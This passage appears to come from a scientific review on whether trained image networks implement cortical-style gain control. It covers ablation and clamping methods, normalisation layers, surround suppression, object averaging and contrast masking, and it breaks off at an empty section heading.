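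The candidate unit should also be clamped both above and below its normal activity. *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons* (Phillips and Hasenstaub, 2016) compared parvalbumin cells with somatostatin cells, a second inhibitory class, in the auditory cortex of awake mice. Silencing somatostatin cells had the larger effect on gain, while silencing parvalbumin cells had the larger additive effect. Activating the two classes revealed no such difference. In the paper's model, small changes in baseline activity, thresholds or the strength of the manipulation determined whether activating and silencing cells led to the same conclusion.

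### What thresholds do to the plot

Rectification can make subtraction look partly divisive. If a target's responses are 5, 10, 20 and 30 and a clamp subtracts 12 from each, the ReLU returns 0, 0, 8 and 18. A line fitted to all four points has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of −5.7. Fitting only the two points that stay above zero gives the correct slope of 1 and intercept of −12.

This effect caused a dispute about the mouse experiments. One group found that activating parvalbumin cells sharpened orientation tuning, which suggested subtraction, while Atallah and colleagues saw no systematic sharpening. Lee, Kwan and Dan (2014), in *Interneuron subtypes and orientation tuning*, then measured the same cells at several light strengths. Stronger light reduced firing and sharpened tuning more, but the sharpening was weak over the range that Atallah and colleagues used.

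Atallah, Scanziani and Carandini argued in a reply to Lee and colleagues that their own equation explained both results. When firing falls far enough, responses to the less favoured orientations reach zero and the tuning curve narrows. When they silenced the parvalbumin cells instead, firing rose to as much as 250% of normal and tuning did not systematically widen. Clamping a network unit at a single extreme value could lead to the same dispute.

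Thresholds elsewhere in the network can also make division look partly like subtraction. Suppose a target unit has a bias of −10 and receives drives of 20, 30 and 40, so it responds with 10, 20 and 30. Halving the drives changes the responses to 0, 5 and 10. Plotting the new responses against the original ones gives a line with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −5, even though the manipulation was purely divisive.

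The reverse happens when a target adds up many rectified inputs. Suppose three images activate two, four and six of its inputs, each at a level of 5, for totals of 10, 20 and 30. Subtracting 1 from every input, with a floor at zero, gives 8, 16 and 24. The target's responses all fall by 20%, because each active input loses a fifth of its level and silent inputs stay at zero. To expose the subtraction, one can use images that differ in how strongly they drive each input. With two inputs at a level of 10, the total falls from 20 to 18, a loss of 10%.

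Seybold, Phillips and colleagues (2015) used a model of this kind to explain recordings from mouse auditory cortex in *Inhibitory Actions Unified by Network Integration*. They activated either parvalbumin or somatostatin cells and classified 139 suppressed units in anaesthetised animals by slope and intercept. Suppression was purely divisive in 62 units, purely subtractive in 23 and mixed in 29, and neither component was significant in the remaining 25. The proportions did not differ significantly between the two inhibitory classes, and even units recorded at the same time often changed in different ways. The plot for one target therefore shows the combined effect of the manipulation on that target, which doesn't identify what the manipulated cells do at their own connections.

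A rule can also fit the data well and still be wrong. Vafaei, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment in marmosets, which are small monkeys (*Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons*, 2026). For each of 495 units, they calculated the ratio and the difference between tuning curves with and without the manipulation. A flat ratio indicates division, and a flat difference indicates subtraction. About 29% of the units showed division and none showed pure subtraction. In another 54%, the ratio was not flat and the manipulation changed the sharpness of tuning.

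The equation from the mouse study still fitted this last group's tuning curves well, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 would be perfect), but it did not predict how their tuning width changed, especially when the experimenters silenced the parvalbumin cells. In a network, where responses carry no noise, the pattern of errors is therefore more informative than the overall fit.

One useful design from this literature predicts the altered responses from the original curve under competing rules. *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes* took each neuron's control curve and made a scaled version and a shifted version, setting negative values in the shifted version to zero. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which simulates a cortical circuit, adds a third rule with saturation and keeps the parameters of the original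 contrast curve fixed, so that a rule can't fit better merely by reshaping that curve.

### Zero, mean or another image's value

The value used to replace a unit's activity matters more for a gain-control unit than for most others. Suppose a target unit has a drive of 8 and divides it by 1 plus the candidate unit's activity. The candidate's activity is 1 on a plain background and 3 on a busy one.

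| Candidate's output | Response, plain background | Response, busy background |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 4 | 2 |
| Set to zero | 8 | 8 |
| Set to its mean, 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Taken from the other image | 2 | 4 |

Setting the candidate to zero removes the gain control but also doubles or quadruples the responses, which may push later layers far outside their usual range. Replacing the candidate with its mean removes only the adjustment to the background, so it tests more cleanly whether the network needs that adjustment. Swapping values between images reverses the adjustment. A prediction that covers all three replacements is much less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that activity will fall.

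In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared ablation methods in a base-size vision transformer by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons and measuring accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With half the neurons ablated, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% when the replacement values were either zero or the mean, and to 39.3% when they came from images of random pixels.

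Zero and mean ablation probably agree here because most of these neurons have activity centred near zero. But a unit after a ReLU is never negative, and a gain-control unit should be active on most images, so its mean may be far from zero. Random pixels are a poor source of replacement values for such a unit because they form a busy, high-contrast image, which could drive a contrast-sensitive unit harder than any photograph does. Values from other photographs with known differences in contrast would be easier to interpret.

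### What a loss of accuracy reveals

Many ablation studies measure only the drop in classification accuracy, which is a poor test for gain control. If removing a unit doubles all the class scores, their order stays the same and accuracy doesn't change. If accuracy does fall, the removed unit might have detected an object, controlled gain or kept later units in their normal range.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) looked for properties of units that predict how much removing them harms classification in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each object class and layer, they sorted units by two measures. Selectivity was the difference between a unit's average response to that class and to other classes, and magnitude was its overall average activity. They divided the units into 16 equal groups, set one group at a time to zero, and counted how many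 places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet, removing such a group from the third convolutional layer lowered the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while removing any one group lowered "junco", a bird, by no more than 60. A simple classifier could identify the target class from units that responded much less to it than to other classes, but removing those units did not affect the network's ability to identify it. The network therefore does not necessarily use the information that an experimenter can read from a group of units.

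A unit that tracks overall contrast should have high magnitude and low selectivity. In MobileNetV2, groups with high magnitude were consistently important, which fits the idea that such units matter. But setting a very active unit to zero is also a larger change than setting a quiet one to zero. Hayne and colleagues note that they measured damage only at the output and not other changes inside the network, where an effect on gain would appear.

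Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raise two objections to removing single units from trained networks. First, the rest of the network developed with the unit present, so removing it doesn't show whether a network trained without the unit's property could still do the task. Second, several units may do the same job. If ten units each add 0.3 to a divisor of 1 + 3, removing one raises the response by only 8%, while removing all ten quadruples it. A researcher who removes units one at a time could easily dismiss all ten.

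They instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, meaning how much more a unit responds to one class than to the others. Penalising it raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about 2%. They also found that selectivity had not simply shifted from single units to combinations of units.

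A similar penalty on contrast saturation or suppression would show whether a network needs gain control to classify well. The experiment would need the same check for combinations of units, since a divisor can easily be spread over a layer. It would not show whether a network trained without the penalty has gain control, because training can produce a useful mechanism that the network could do without.

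A network's accuracy alone is not a reliable test of whether its inhibitory units normalise activity. Eyono and colleagues trained such units to normalise activity in a small image classifier. The units did so, but the classifier was still less accurate than one with built-in layer normalisation. It matched that classifier only after the researchers also normalised the error signals that adjust the weights during training.

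### When a normalisation layer does the rescaling

In a vision transformer or ConvNeXt, removing almost any strongly active unit can produce exactly the pattern expected from divisive gain control. Suppose the 12 in the earlier token with values 3, 4 and 12 comes from a wheel detector. Under RMS normalisation, removing the detector's output multiplies the other two values by 2.6, with no intercept, only because the layer divides by a smaller number.

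To remedy this, the experimenter can freeze the divisors by running the intact network on an image and saving the divisor of every later normalisation layer, then ablating the unit and rerunning the same image with the saved divisors. In the example, the first two channels then don't change, so the whole effect came from the built-in division. If the slopes still change with every later divisor frozen, something else in the network must be changing the gain.

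Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean over the channels. In the example, that mean is 6.33 with the detector and 2.33 without it. If the experimenter freezes only the division, the change in the mean shifts every channel by the same amount, which looks like subtraction, so the experimenter must freeze the mean too. Attention weights can also change when a token changes, and freezing them in a further run separates their effect from the others.

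The difference between the normal run and the frozen run measures how much a unit acts through the built-in divider. The earlier comparison of GPT-2 neurons with and without layer normalisation is a precedent. ResNet-50 has nothing to freeze, provided its batch normalisation is in test mode.

### Very large activations in current models

Built-in normalisation also gives some very large activations their influence. In the video generator that Cheng and colleagues studied, one dominant channel reduces how much the next block adds to a token. Their experiment is a good model for clamping because they set the channel to a series of values, from zero to 5.5 times the largest value among the tokens, instead of only deleting it. They compared 100 pairs of generated videos and found that the updates to the altered tokens shrank steadily as the channel's value rose.

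They also measured unaltered tokens in the middle of the frame. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, added nearly the normal amount to these tokens. Erasing the channel elsewhere made attention add 7% more, and raising the channel to 2.5 times the maximum made attention add 11% less. This is consistent with a separate divisor for each token, with some of the effect spreading through attention. A run with frozen divisors would test that explanation directly.

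When one channel grows alone, normalisation shrinks the others before they reach the next block, and in the video model this was enough to halve the updates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which studies language models, argues that one channel can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes, because the block's inputs are normalised. That would be true if all the channels grew together. The effect of a single large channel in another model depends on how much the next block uses the channels that shrink.

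A signal that sets the scale of other activity need not respond to the image. In the image generator DiT-XL, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found very large activations in every layer. Their size depended mainly on the timestep, which marks how far the network has got in turning noise into a picture, and hardly at all on the text prompt. Any gain control based on them would follow the stage of generation instead of contrast.

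The evidence is less direct for networks that recognise images. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) confirmed that models with more than 300 million parameters tend to develop a few tokens with unusually large values. In DINOv2-G, these tokens held little information about their own patch but more about the image as a whole. Adding registers, which are extra tokens with no patch of their own, removed the large values from the patches without reducing performance. But this doesn't rule out a role for the large values in gain control, because the registers may have taken over that role.

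These experiments tested what the tokens encode. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* has a similar aim, and uses sparse autoencoders to split such tokens into features, then removes each feature in turn. Jiang and colleagues also found neurons in DINOv2-L that can move the large values to other patches, and these could be used to test for gain. One could move a large value away from a patch, first with the divisors free to change and then with them frozen, and check whether that token's other channels grow by a common factor. Even if they did, the effect would resemble gain control in cortex only if the size of the large value also followed contrast.

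### Calibrating the experiment

Before applying any of this to an unknown unit, it makes sense to try it on networks where the answer is known. The networks that Eyono and colleagues trained are suitable positive controls. They have one inhibitory population whose output the network subtracts and another by whose square root it divides:

response = ReLU((excitation − subtractive inhibition) / √(divisive inhibition))

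Doubling the divisive population's output should therefore give a slope of 1/√2, or 0.71, and an intercept of zero. An analysis that gives anything else is faulty.

The subtractive population is a harder test because its effect depends on the divisor. Raising subtractive inhibition by 1 lowers the response by 1 where the divisor is 1, but by only 0.5 where the divisor is 2. A varied set of images therefore gives no single intercept, even though these units only subtract. Clamping the divisive population at the same time makes the shift constant. Eyono and colleagues also trained a version with subtraction alone, which normalised activity less well. This version can be used to check that the method doesn't give false positives for direct division.

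A ReLU network without biases cannot produce contrast saturation, so it is a useful negative control for it. However, clamping one of its units at any fixed value other than zero adds a bias. If a target unit computes ReLU(v − u) and the experimenter holds u at 0.4, the target's response to contrast no longer follows a straight line through zero. Setting units to zero or multiplying their normal activity by a constant avoids this problem. The network is an imperfect negative control for division, because a large enough bias-free network can partly imitate division.

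Ablation needs an untrained control too, because even in a vision transformer with random weights, removing a unit that increases the norm of a token's vector will raise the other normalised channels by a common factor. The test should compare the trained network with this baseline, and compare the candidate unit with other units that have similar average activity and outgoing weights. If removing these matched units changes the slopes just as much, the candidate has no special role in gain control, even if removing it greatly reduces accuracy.

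## Do trained units suppress one another as cortical neurons do?

Most published experiments on suppression in trained networks change the image without manipulating the units directly. They can therefore show signatures of gain control, and sometimes rule out a mechanism, but they can't identify a gain-control stage.

Surround suppression has had the most thorough test. In cortex, a surround with the same orientation as the centre suppresses a cell more than a surround at right angles. According to *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity*, a study of recordings from people's early visual cortex, this is thought to make potential objects stand out, because responses are stronger where orientation changes. In *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023) tested whether networks trained only to classify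 photographs show the same pattern.

The study used an AlexNet and a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The AlexNet had batch normalisation instead of the original's local response normalisation, and the VGG16's convolutional layers had no normalisation. Neither network could divide a unit's response by current activity in the layers studied, so any suppression had to come from weights, biases, ReLUs and maximum pooling.

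### Finding the centre of a unit

Physiologists define the surround as the region where a stimulus evokes no response alone but changes the response to a stimulus in the centre. A convolutional unit has no such border inside its receptive field, so Pan and colleagues borrowed a procedure from V1 experiments. For the middle unit of each channel, they searched 12 orientations, 24 stripe widths and three sizes for the grating that excited it most, averaging over eight phases. They then varied that grating's diameter and defined the centre as the smallest diameter that gave at least 95% of the peak response. The surround ran from just outside the centre to the edge of the receptive field.

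The grating tests included only units whose centre covered 30% to 70% of the receptive field's diameter and whose response varied with orientation. About half the units met these criteria in every layer except the early ones. The criteria probably favour suppression, since they exclude units whose response keeps growing up to the edge of the receptive field. But they don't determine which surround suppresses a unit most, which was the main question.

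The separation was imperfect because some units responded clearly to the surround alone, although the average response was weak and hardly depended on the surround's orientation.

### Surrounds that resemble the centre

Pan and colleagues kept the centre at each unit's preferred orientation and rotated the surround. In most layers of AlexNet and VGG16, the average response was lowest when the two orientations matched. The exceptions were AlexNet's first layer and VGG16's fourth, where few units had receptive fields large enough to test. In some VGG16 layers, a surround of a different orientation raised the response. Suppression was weaker in early layers, and its strength was closest to the V1 data in AlexNet's third layer and VGG16's tenth. As in V1, the surround's orientation mattered less when the centre had low contrast.

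Many units had noisy curves, and in some the most suppressive surround did not match the centre. Most units were not very selective for orientation. Averaging can hide this, because lining up every unit's curve at its highest point produces a peak even from noise. The untrained networks also showed such a peak for the centre, but their surround curves were flat, so only the trained networks had a relationship between the two curves.

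Training also greatly increased suppression, which Pan and colleagues measured as the fraction of its peak response that a unit loses when the grating grows. In AlexNet's third layer and VGG16's ninth, most trained units scored close to 1 and most untrained ones close to 0. A score of 1 means that the larger grating reduces the unit's response to zero, which division alone can't do. Subtracting inhibition from excitation can, because a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever inhibition is the larger of the two, so these scores are a first hint that the suppression is subtractive.

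Gratings are a poor stimulus for later layers, whose units respond more strongly to more complex patterns. Pan and colleagues therefore used optimisation to generate the images in two steps. They first adjusted the centre for 500 iterations to maximise the unit's response, keeping the surround grey. They then fixed the centre and adjusted the surround, either to lower the response as far as possible or to raise it. They optimised the unit's sum before the ReLU, because the gradient after the ReLU is zero when the unit is silent.

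The surrounds that most suppressed a unit's response tended to look like the centre, while those that most increased it tended to look different. For example, if the centre held a swirl, the suppressive surround could contain several swirls. In every layer, the average colour of the centre correlated positively with that of the suppressive surround and negatively with that of the surround that increased the response. A broader comparison, using features from another network, gave the same result in most layers, though the result depended somewhat on the features chosen. Units whose surrounds formed object-like shapes were often exceptions. In untrained networks, the optimiser produced only noise.

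### Following a change in the centre

When the centre grating is turned away from a V1 cell's preferred orientation, the orientation of the most suppressive surround turns with it. A unit with fixed negative weights for vertical stripes in its surround would not show this shift, because it would always respond least to a vertical surround. Pan and colleagues turned the centre by 15°, 30° and 45° and found the same shift as in V1, on average, from the sixth layer of VGG16 onwards. The shift was less pronounced in AlexNet.

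The effect extended beyond gratings. In the later layers of VGG16, when the colour channels of the optimised centre were swapped, the most suppressive surround tended to take on the new colours. For some units, the surround also changed to match when the whole centre was replaced by another unit's preferred pattern.

Earlier successful models of surround effects let the centre and surround interact nonlinearly, often through division. Pan and colleagues offer a toy model that needs only subtraction, rectification and a second layer. It has two first-layer units, one for pattern A and one for pattern B. Each unit gives its own pattern a weight of +1 in the centre and −0.8 in the surround, and ignores the other pattern. An output unit adds their rectified responses, with more weight on the first. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, the output is

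output = ReLU(A_c − 0.8·A_s) + 0.5·ReLU(B_c − 0.8·B_s)

where c and s stand for the amount of each pattern in the centre and surround. The last column of the table shows what happens without the two ReLUs.

| Centre | Surround | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Output without ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
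| B | A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without the ReLUs, surround A always lowers the output most, because unit A has the larger weight. With them, surround A has no effect on centre B, because unit A is already silent and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Only surround B can reduce the activity that centre B evokes, so the most suppressive surround matches the centre. Pan and colleagues also ran their optimiser on a version with horizontal and vertical filters. When they swapped the centre, the surround that the optimiser designed changed from horizontal to roughly vertical.

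In this toy model, a matching surround always leaves 20% of the response and a mismatched one leaves all of it. A unit that divides by a separate pool for each pattern could give the same results. The two can be distinguished by keeping the surround at full contrast and lowering the centre to 0.8. The toy model's response would drop to zero, while a unit that divides by 5 would still respond at 0.16. Dimming the centre and surround together wouldn't distinguish them, because the toy model has no biases and the fraction stays at 20%.

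In a similar experiment on the trained networks, Pan and colleagues kept the surround at full contrast, varied the contrast of the centre, and fitted two models, each with one adjustable number. One subtracted a constant from the response and set negative results to zero, and the other divided the response by a constant. Subtraction fitted better in most layers, especially the early ones, but Pan and colleagues concluded that the suppression was not purely subtractive. Neither model had a flexible output curve, so a better fit for division in some units would not have shown that they divide.

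The toy model assumes that the first-layer units have surrounds opposed to their centres. In AlexNet's second layer, Pan and colleagues found example units whose strongest inputs had weights of one sign in the middle and the opposite sign around it, as the model requires. Physiologists have also proposed that the shift in V1 occurs because part of the surround stimulus leaks into the centre. A surround at the cell's preferred orientation would then excite the cell as well as suppress it, so a surround matching the non-preferred centre would be more suppressive. Pan and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect in networks, since it's unclear why the effect would then be more common in higher layers.

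### Mismatches with cortex

In V1, the surround's effect on a cell depends on its position as well as its pattern. Two patches of the preferred orientation suppress the cell most when they lie beyond the ends of the central grating, in line with its stripes. Patches oriented at right angles to the preferred orientation facilitate the cell most at those same positions. In the networks, moving the patches made a statistically significant difference in some layers, but the effect was small and varied with position differently than in V1. Pan and colleagues found no individual unit that matched the cortical pattern among those they examined.

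*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) reports that, in a model of image-generating diffusion networks, disturbing a strongly active model neuron excites others in line with its preferred orientation. The paper relates this to evidence that surrounds in V1 can switch from suppressing neurons to facilitating them at low contrast. Experiments that stimulate single V1 neurons while showing high-contrast gratings have instead found that nearby neurons are suppressed.

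The networks also differ from V1 in how contrast affects preferred grating size. A V1 cell typically responds best to a larger grating when contrast is low. When Pan and colleagues repeated their size measurements at 17% of normal contrast, the preferred size increased significantly only in VGG16's eighth layer, and it decreased significantly in some later layers.

Positive homogeneity explains part of this, since without biases the peak of the size curve can't move as the stimulus gets stronger. Biases make a shift possible, but training these networks to classify photographs did not reliably produce the cortical shift. By contrast, *Analysis of the stabilized supralinear network* (2012) describes a circuit of connected excitatory and inhibitory cells whose preferred stimulus width, measured as a range of orientations rather than a distance in the image, shrinks steadily as the stimulus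 gets stronger. The circuit's response to two crossed gratings is larger than the sum of its responses to each one when the gratings are weak, and smaller than that sum when they are strong.

The results for textures are harder to classify as a match or a mismatch. In V2, the next cortical area, enlarging a patch of natural texture suppresses cells less than enlarging a patch of noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies. Pan and colleagues made 225 textures from 15 photographs, with matching noise, and found that noise also caused more suppression in most layers of both networks. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the section heading and figures support this result.) Divisive models based on the similarity of centre and surround don't predict this difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns to suppress noise because it carries no information about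 an image's class.

However, each unit was tested with the five textures it most preferred to the matching noise. If that preference was measured with large patches, this selection would favour textures that cause little suppression. The networks also failed to reproduce the cortical finding that gratings cause more suppression than textures or noise.

### Several objects in one image

Suppression between objects may be another form of gain control. This literature sometimes uses "normalisation" to cover more than division. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) uses the word for any departure from the sum of the responses to the separate stimuli. In monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT), a neuron's response to several objects is often close to the average of its responses to each object alone.

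Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, looked for such averaging in VGG-16. They showed the network 49 greyscale objects at three positions, singly and in 200 random pairs and 200 random triplets. Using only units that distinguished between objects at all three positions, they plotted the response to each group against the sum of the responses to its members. Averaging would give a slope of 0.50 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets. In the last fully connected layer, the slopes were 0.60 and 0.42. The slopes fell almost steadily through the later layers towards the values found in monkeys. Jacob and colleagues reported the same kind of effect in AlexNet, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

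The slopes rule out plain summing, but they don't identify the rule that the units follow. Suppose a unit's responses to single objects are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Different rules for combining them then give these slopes:

| Rule | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximum, line forced through zero | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Maximum, line free to cross the axis anywhere | 0.50 | 0.30 |
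| Average | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A unit that takes the maximum can therefore have the same slope for pairs as one that averages, although its points would scatter around the line, whereas averages would fall exactly on it.

Dividing a unit's drive by a pool can closely match the VGG-16 slopes. If n objects each add 1 to both the drive and the pool, and the divisor is the pool plus 0.5, the response is n / (0.5 + n), which is 0.67 for one object, 0.80 for two and 0.86 for three. The response to a pair is then 0.60 times the sum of the single responses, and the response to a triplet is 0.43 times that sum. But a unit with no pool gives the same numbers if its own drive x passes through the fixed curve x / (0.5 + x).

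Pairs are more informative when one object evokes no response on its own. In the example, adding that object would lower the response from 0.67 to 0.40 under division by a pool, leave it at 0.67 under the fixed curve, a sum or a maximum, and halve it under averaging. A single slope calculated over all pairs mixes these cases with the others, so it would be better to analyse them separately. Varying the contrasts would still be necessary to rule out subtraction.

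### A perfect score from a random network

Jacob and colleagues also tested a VGG-16 with random weights, and its slope for pairs was exactly 0.50. By that measure, it came closer to averaging than the trained network did, because its units responded in almost the same way to every image. In the last fully connected layer, the activity patterns for pairs of natural images had a mean correlation of 0.98. If a unit responds with 5 to a cup, 5 to a shoe and 5 to both together, its response to the pair is half the sum of its responses to each object. Three objects would likewise give a slope of one third.

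Jacob and colleagues therefore counted multiple-object normalisation as absent from the random network and present in the trained ones. This was reasonable, but it depended on a separate check of selectivity, which the slope doesn't measure. An untrained control can reproduce a signature for a trivial reason, and so can an unselective unit in a trained network. The comparison should include only units that respond differently to different objects, chosen by the same criterion in both networks. Jacob and colleagues required only some variation across objects, which is too weak because even tiny differences pass.

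An average slope can also hide differences between units. If half the units add their responses to two objects and the other half don't respond when both appear, the average slope is 0.5 even though no unit averages its responses. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared individual responses in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with IT data. The networks' responses to pairs were typically between the average and the sum of their responses to the single objects, and were more scattered than the neurons' responses.

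Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, examined this problem by comparing five networks with brain scans of people who saw the same kinds of object. In the lateral occipital cortex, a human region comparable to monkey IT, the average slope was 0.57 for the most reliable measurement points. The slopes of 8 of the 15 network layers did not differ significantly from it. But layers with similar slopes could have very different distributions. The points were spread evenly around the line in a ResNet-50 layer with a slope of 0.576, as in the brain, but not in a GoogLeNet layer with a slope of 0.529.

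They also correlated the whole activity pattern for each pair with the average of the patterns for its two objects. This test is stricter because opposite departures from averaging in different units don't cancel out. In the human data, the average predicted the pair's pattern as well as the noise allowed. The networks deviated significantly from the human result. One of the five networks, CORnet-S, has recurrent connections, but its slopes were not noticeably more brain-like.

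Even in monkeys, division does not always produce averaging. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from patches of IT where neighbouring cells all prefer faces or all prefer bodies. The normalisation equation explained the cells' responses, even though the response to two objects was often close to the response to the preferred object alone. Suppose the pool in a face patch responds strongly to faces and very weakly to houses. Adding a house to a face then barely changes the drive or the divisor, so the response stays near that for the face alone. A network could therefore divide by a pool of similar units and still fail a test for averaging. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* notes that several earlier studies had fitted a weighted average without testing the normalisation model directly.

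### Transformers and other recent designs

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, repeated the object test on 32 networks, including vision transformers, ConvNeXt, and Swin, a transformer that processes the image in small windows. Some were trained on labelled objects, scenes or faces, and others without labels. They report object normalisation in every network, but they counted a property as present whenever its score was above zero. The score for this test appears to be the slope, in which case a network that simply added its responses would also have passed. They tested no untrained networks.

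The missing control matters more for transformers than for VGG-16, because the division built into transformers affects the slope. Suppose a transformer's final token is the sum of one vector per object, and the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles. RMS normalisation then divides the sum by √2 to restore the standard length, so every unit's response to the pair is 0.71 times the sum of its responses to the single objects, regardless of training. The slope gets closer to 0.5 as the two vectors become more similar. Attention can also produce averaging directly. If a token puts all its attention weight on an object shown alone, and half on each object in a pair, it passes on the average of the pair's values.

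The surround experiment seems not to have been repeated on transformers. It would need changes, because attention lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image. One could still define the centre by growing a grating around a patch, but the untrained control and the runs with frozen divisors would be essential.

### Crossed gratings

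Cross-orientation suppression is the most familiar sign of gain control in V1, but few studies have tested for it directly in trained networks. No published study seems to have tested image classifiers with a full grid of grating and mask contrasts, although studies of contrast masking in large current models come close. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest equivalent, using networks trained to predict the responses of neurons in mouse V1.

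Their baseline network had two convolutional layers with ReLUs and no normalisation. On 161 model neurons, they ran the same kind of test as Burg and colleagues, with nine contrasts each for the preferred patch and the mask. They counted a neuron as suppressed if the mask reduced its response by more than 10% in any of the 81 combinations, which is a lenient criterion. In an example neuron from the baseline network, the mask already suppressed the response when the preferred patch had a contrast of only 7.1%.

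Deng and colleagues then added either subtraction or division after the first ReLU. Both operations combined each unit's activity with that of nearby positions in the same channel. Subtraction gave the largest share of neurons with surround suppression, followed by division and then the baseline. For crossed gratings, the share of suppressed neurons was higher with division than in the baseline and tended to be lower with subtraction. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their summary that neither operation helps with cross-orientation suppression. Units for different orientations usually belong to different channels, so neither operation pools activity across orientations.

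Batch normalisation also increased the share of neurons with cross-orientation suppression, although after training it only multiplies each response by one fixed number and adds another. It must have changed the weights the network learned, so a rise in suppression after adding a normalisation layer doesn't show that the layer itself causes the suppression.

All these networks end in an exponential. Subtracting before an exponential is the same as dividing after it, so the networks' outputs alone can't show whether the suppression is subtractive or divisive.

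## Do trained networks adjust to contrast as the visual system does?

AlexNet and VGG16 mostly did not show V1's preference for larger gratings at low contrast. Contrast also affects vision in several other ways, many of which psychologists have measured by asking people what they can see. Researchers can repeat these experiments on large current models, but the results describe the network as a whole rather than its individual units.

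The simplest measurement is the detection threshold, the lowest contrast at which an observer can tell a pattern from plain grey. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 means a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle. In people, sensitivity peaks at a few stripes per degree and falls for broader and finer stripes.

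Contrast masking is the rise in a pattern's threshold when the pattern lies on top of another, the mask. Contrast constancy means that, well above threshold, broad and fine stripes of equal physical contrast look about equally strong, even though their thresholds differ.

### Why gain control predicts masking

Division flattens a unit's response at high contrast, so the unit needs a larger increase in contrast there to change its response by the same amount. The unit from the first worked example responds to its preferred grating with c² / (0.04 + c²). This example assumes that an observer notices a test when it adds 0.05 to that response, and that the mask is the same grating as the test.

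| Mask contrast | Response to the mask alone | Smallest noticeable test contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.076 |

As the mask's contrast increases, the threshold falls and then rises. People show the same dip when a faint mask has the same phase as the test. In the example, squaring causes the dip and the flattening of the curve causes the rise.

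A fixed curve acting on the unit's own drive would give the same table, so masking by the same pattern doesn't require a normalisation pool. A mask at right angles is a better check. At contrast 0.4 it raises this unit's threshold from 0.046 to 0.103, whereas with a fixed curve it would have no effect. Plain subtraction wouldn't raise the threshold either, unless it silenced the unit, because the test pattern adds the same amount to the response however much is subtracted.

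### Forty-five models, nine tests

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, ran tests of this kind on 45 models. Most were image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The encoders included DINO and DINOv2, trained on images without labels; OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions; and SAM, trained to outline objects.

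Because an encoder outputs only a feature vector, Cai and colleagues tested whether it detects a pattern by giving it two images, one with the pattern and one without, and measuring the angle between the two feature vectors. They also tried ordinary distances, but the angle agreed best with the human data.

Six of the nine tests measured detection on a plain background, two measured masking and one measured constancy. For detection and masking, the researchers multiplied each human threshold by factors from 0.5 to 2 and calculated the rank correlation between the factor and the angle. A score of 1 means the angle depends only on how far the test lies above or below the human threshold.

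The eight versions of DINOv2 scored between 0.72 and 0.95 with a grating as the mask, and between 0.80 and 0.98 with noise. The best OpenCLIP encoder scored 0.88 with the grating and 0.96 with noise. ColorVideoVDP, a program that explicitly models human vision, scored only 0.74 and 0.76.

Detection was much less human-like. For grey striped patches on a plain background, DINOv2 scored between 0.40 and 0.53, although even ColorVideoVDP reached only 0.55. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP showed partial constancy, roughly following the human matches but responding too weakly to the broadest stripes.

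Larger models were not consistently better aligned with people. With the grating mask, the largest DINOv2 with registers scored 0.72 and a much smaller version scored 0.95. The main paper says the scores appear unrelated to performance on other tasks, but its supplement reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 between that performance and the masking and constancy results in three model families.

Cai and colleagues suggest that networks learn masking because natural images often contain overlapping patterns but rarely contain barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. They note that their method can't identify causes.

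### Masking without gain control

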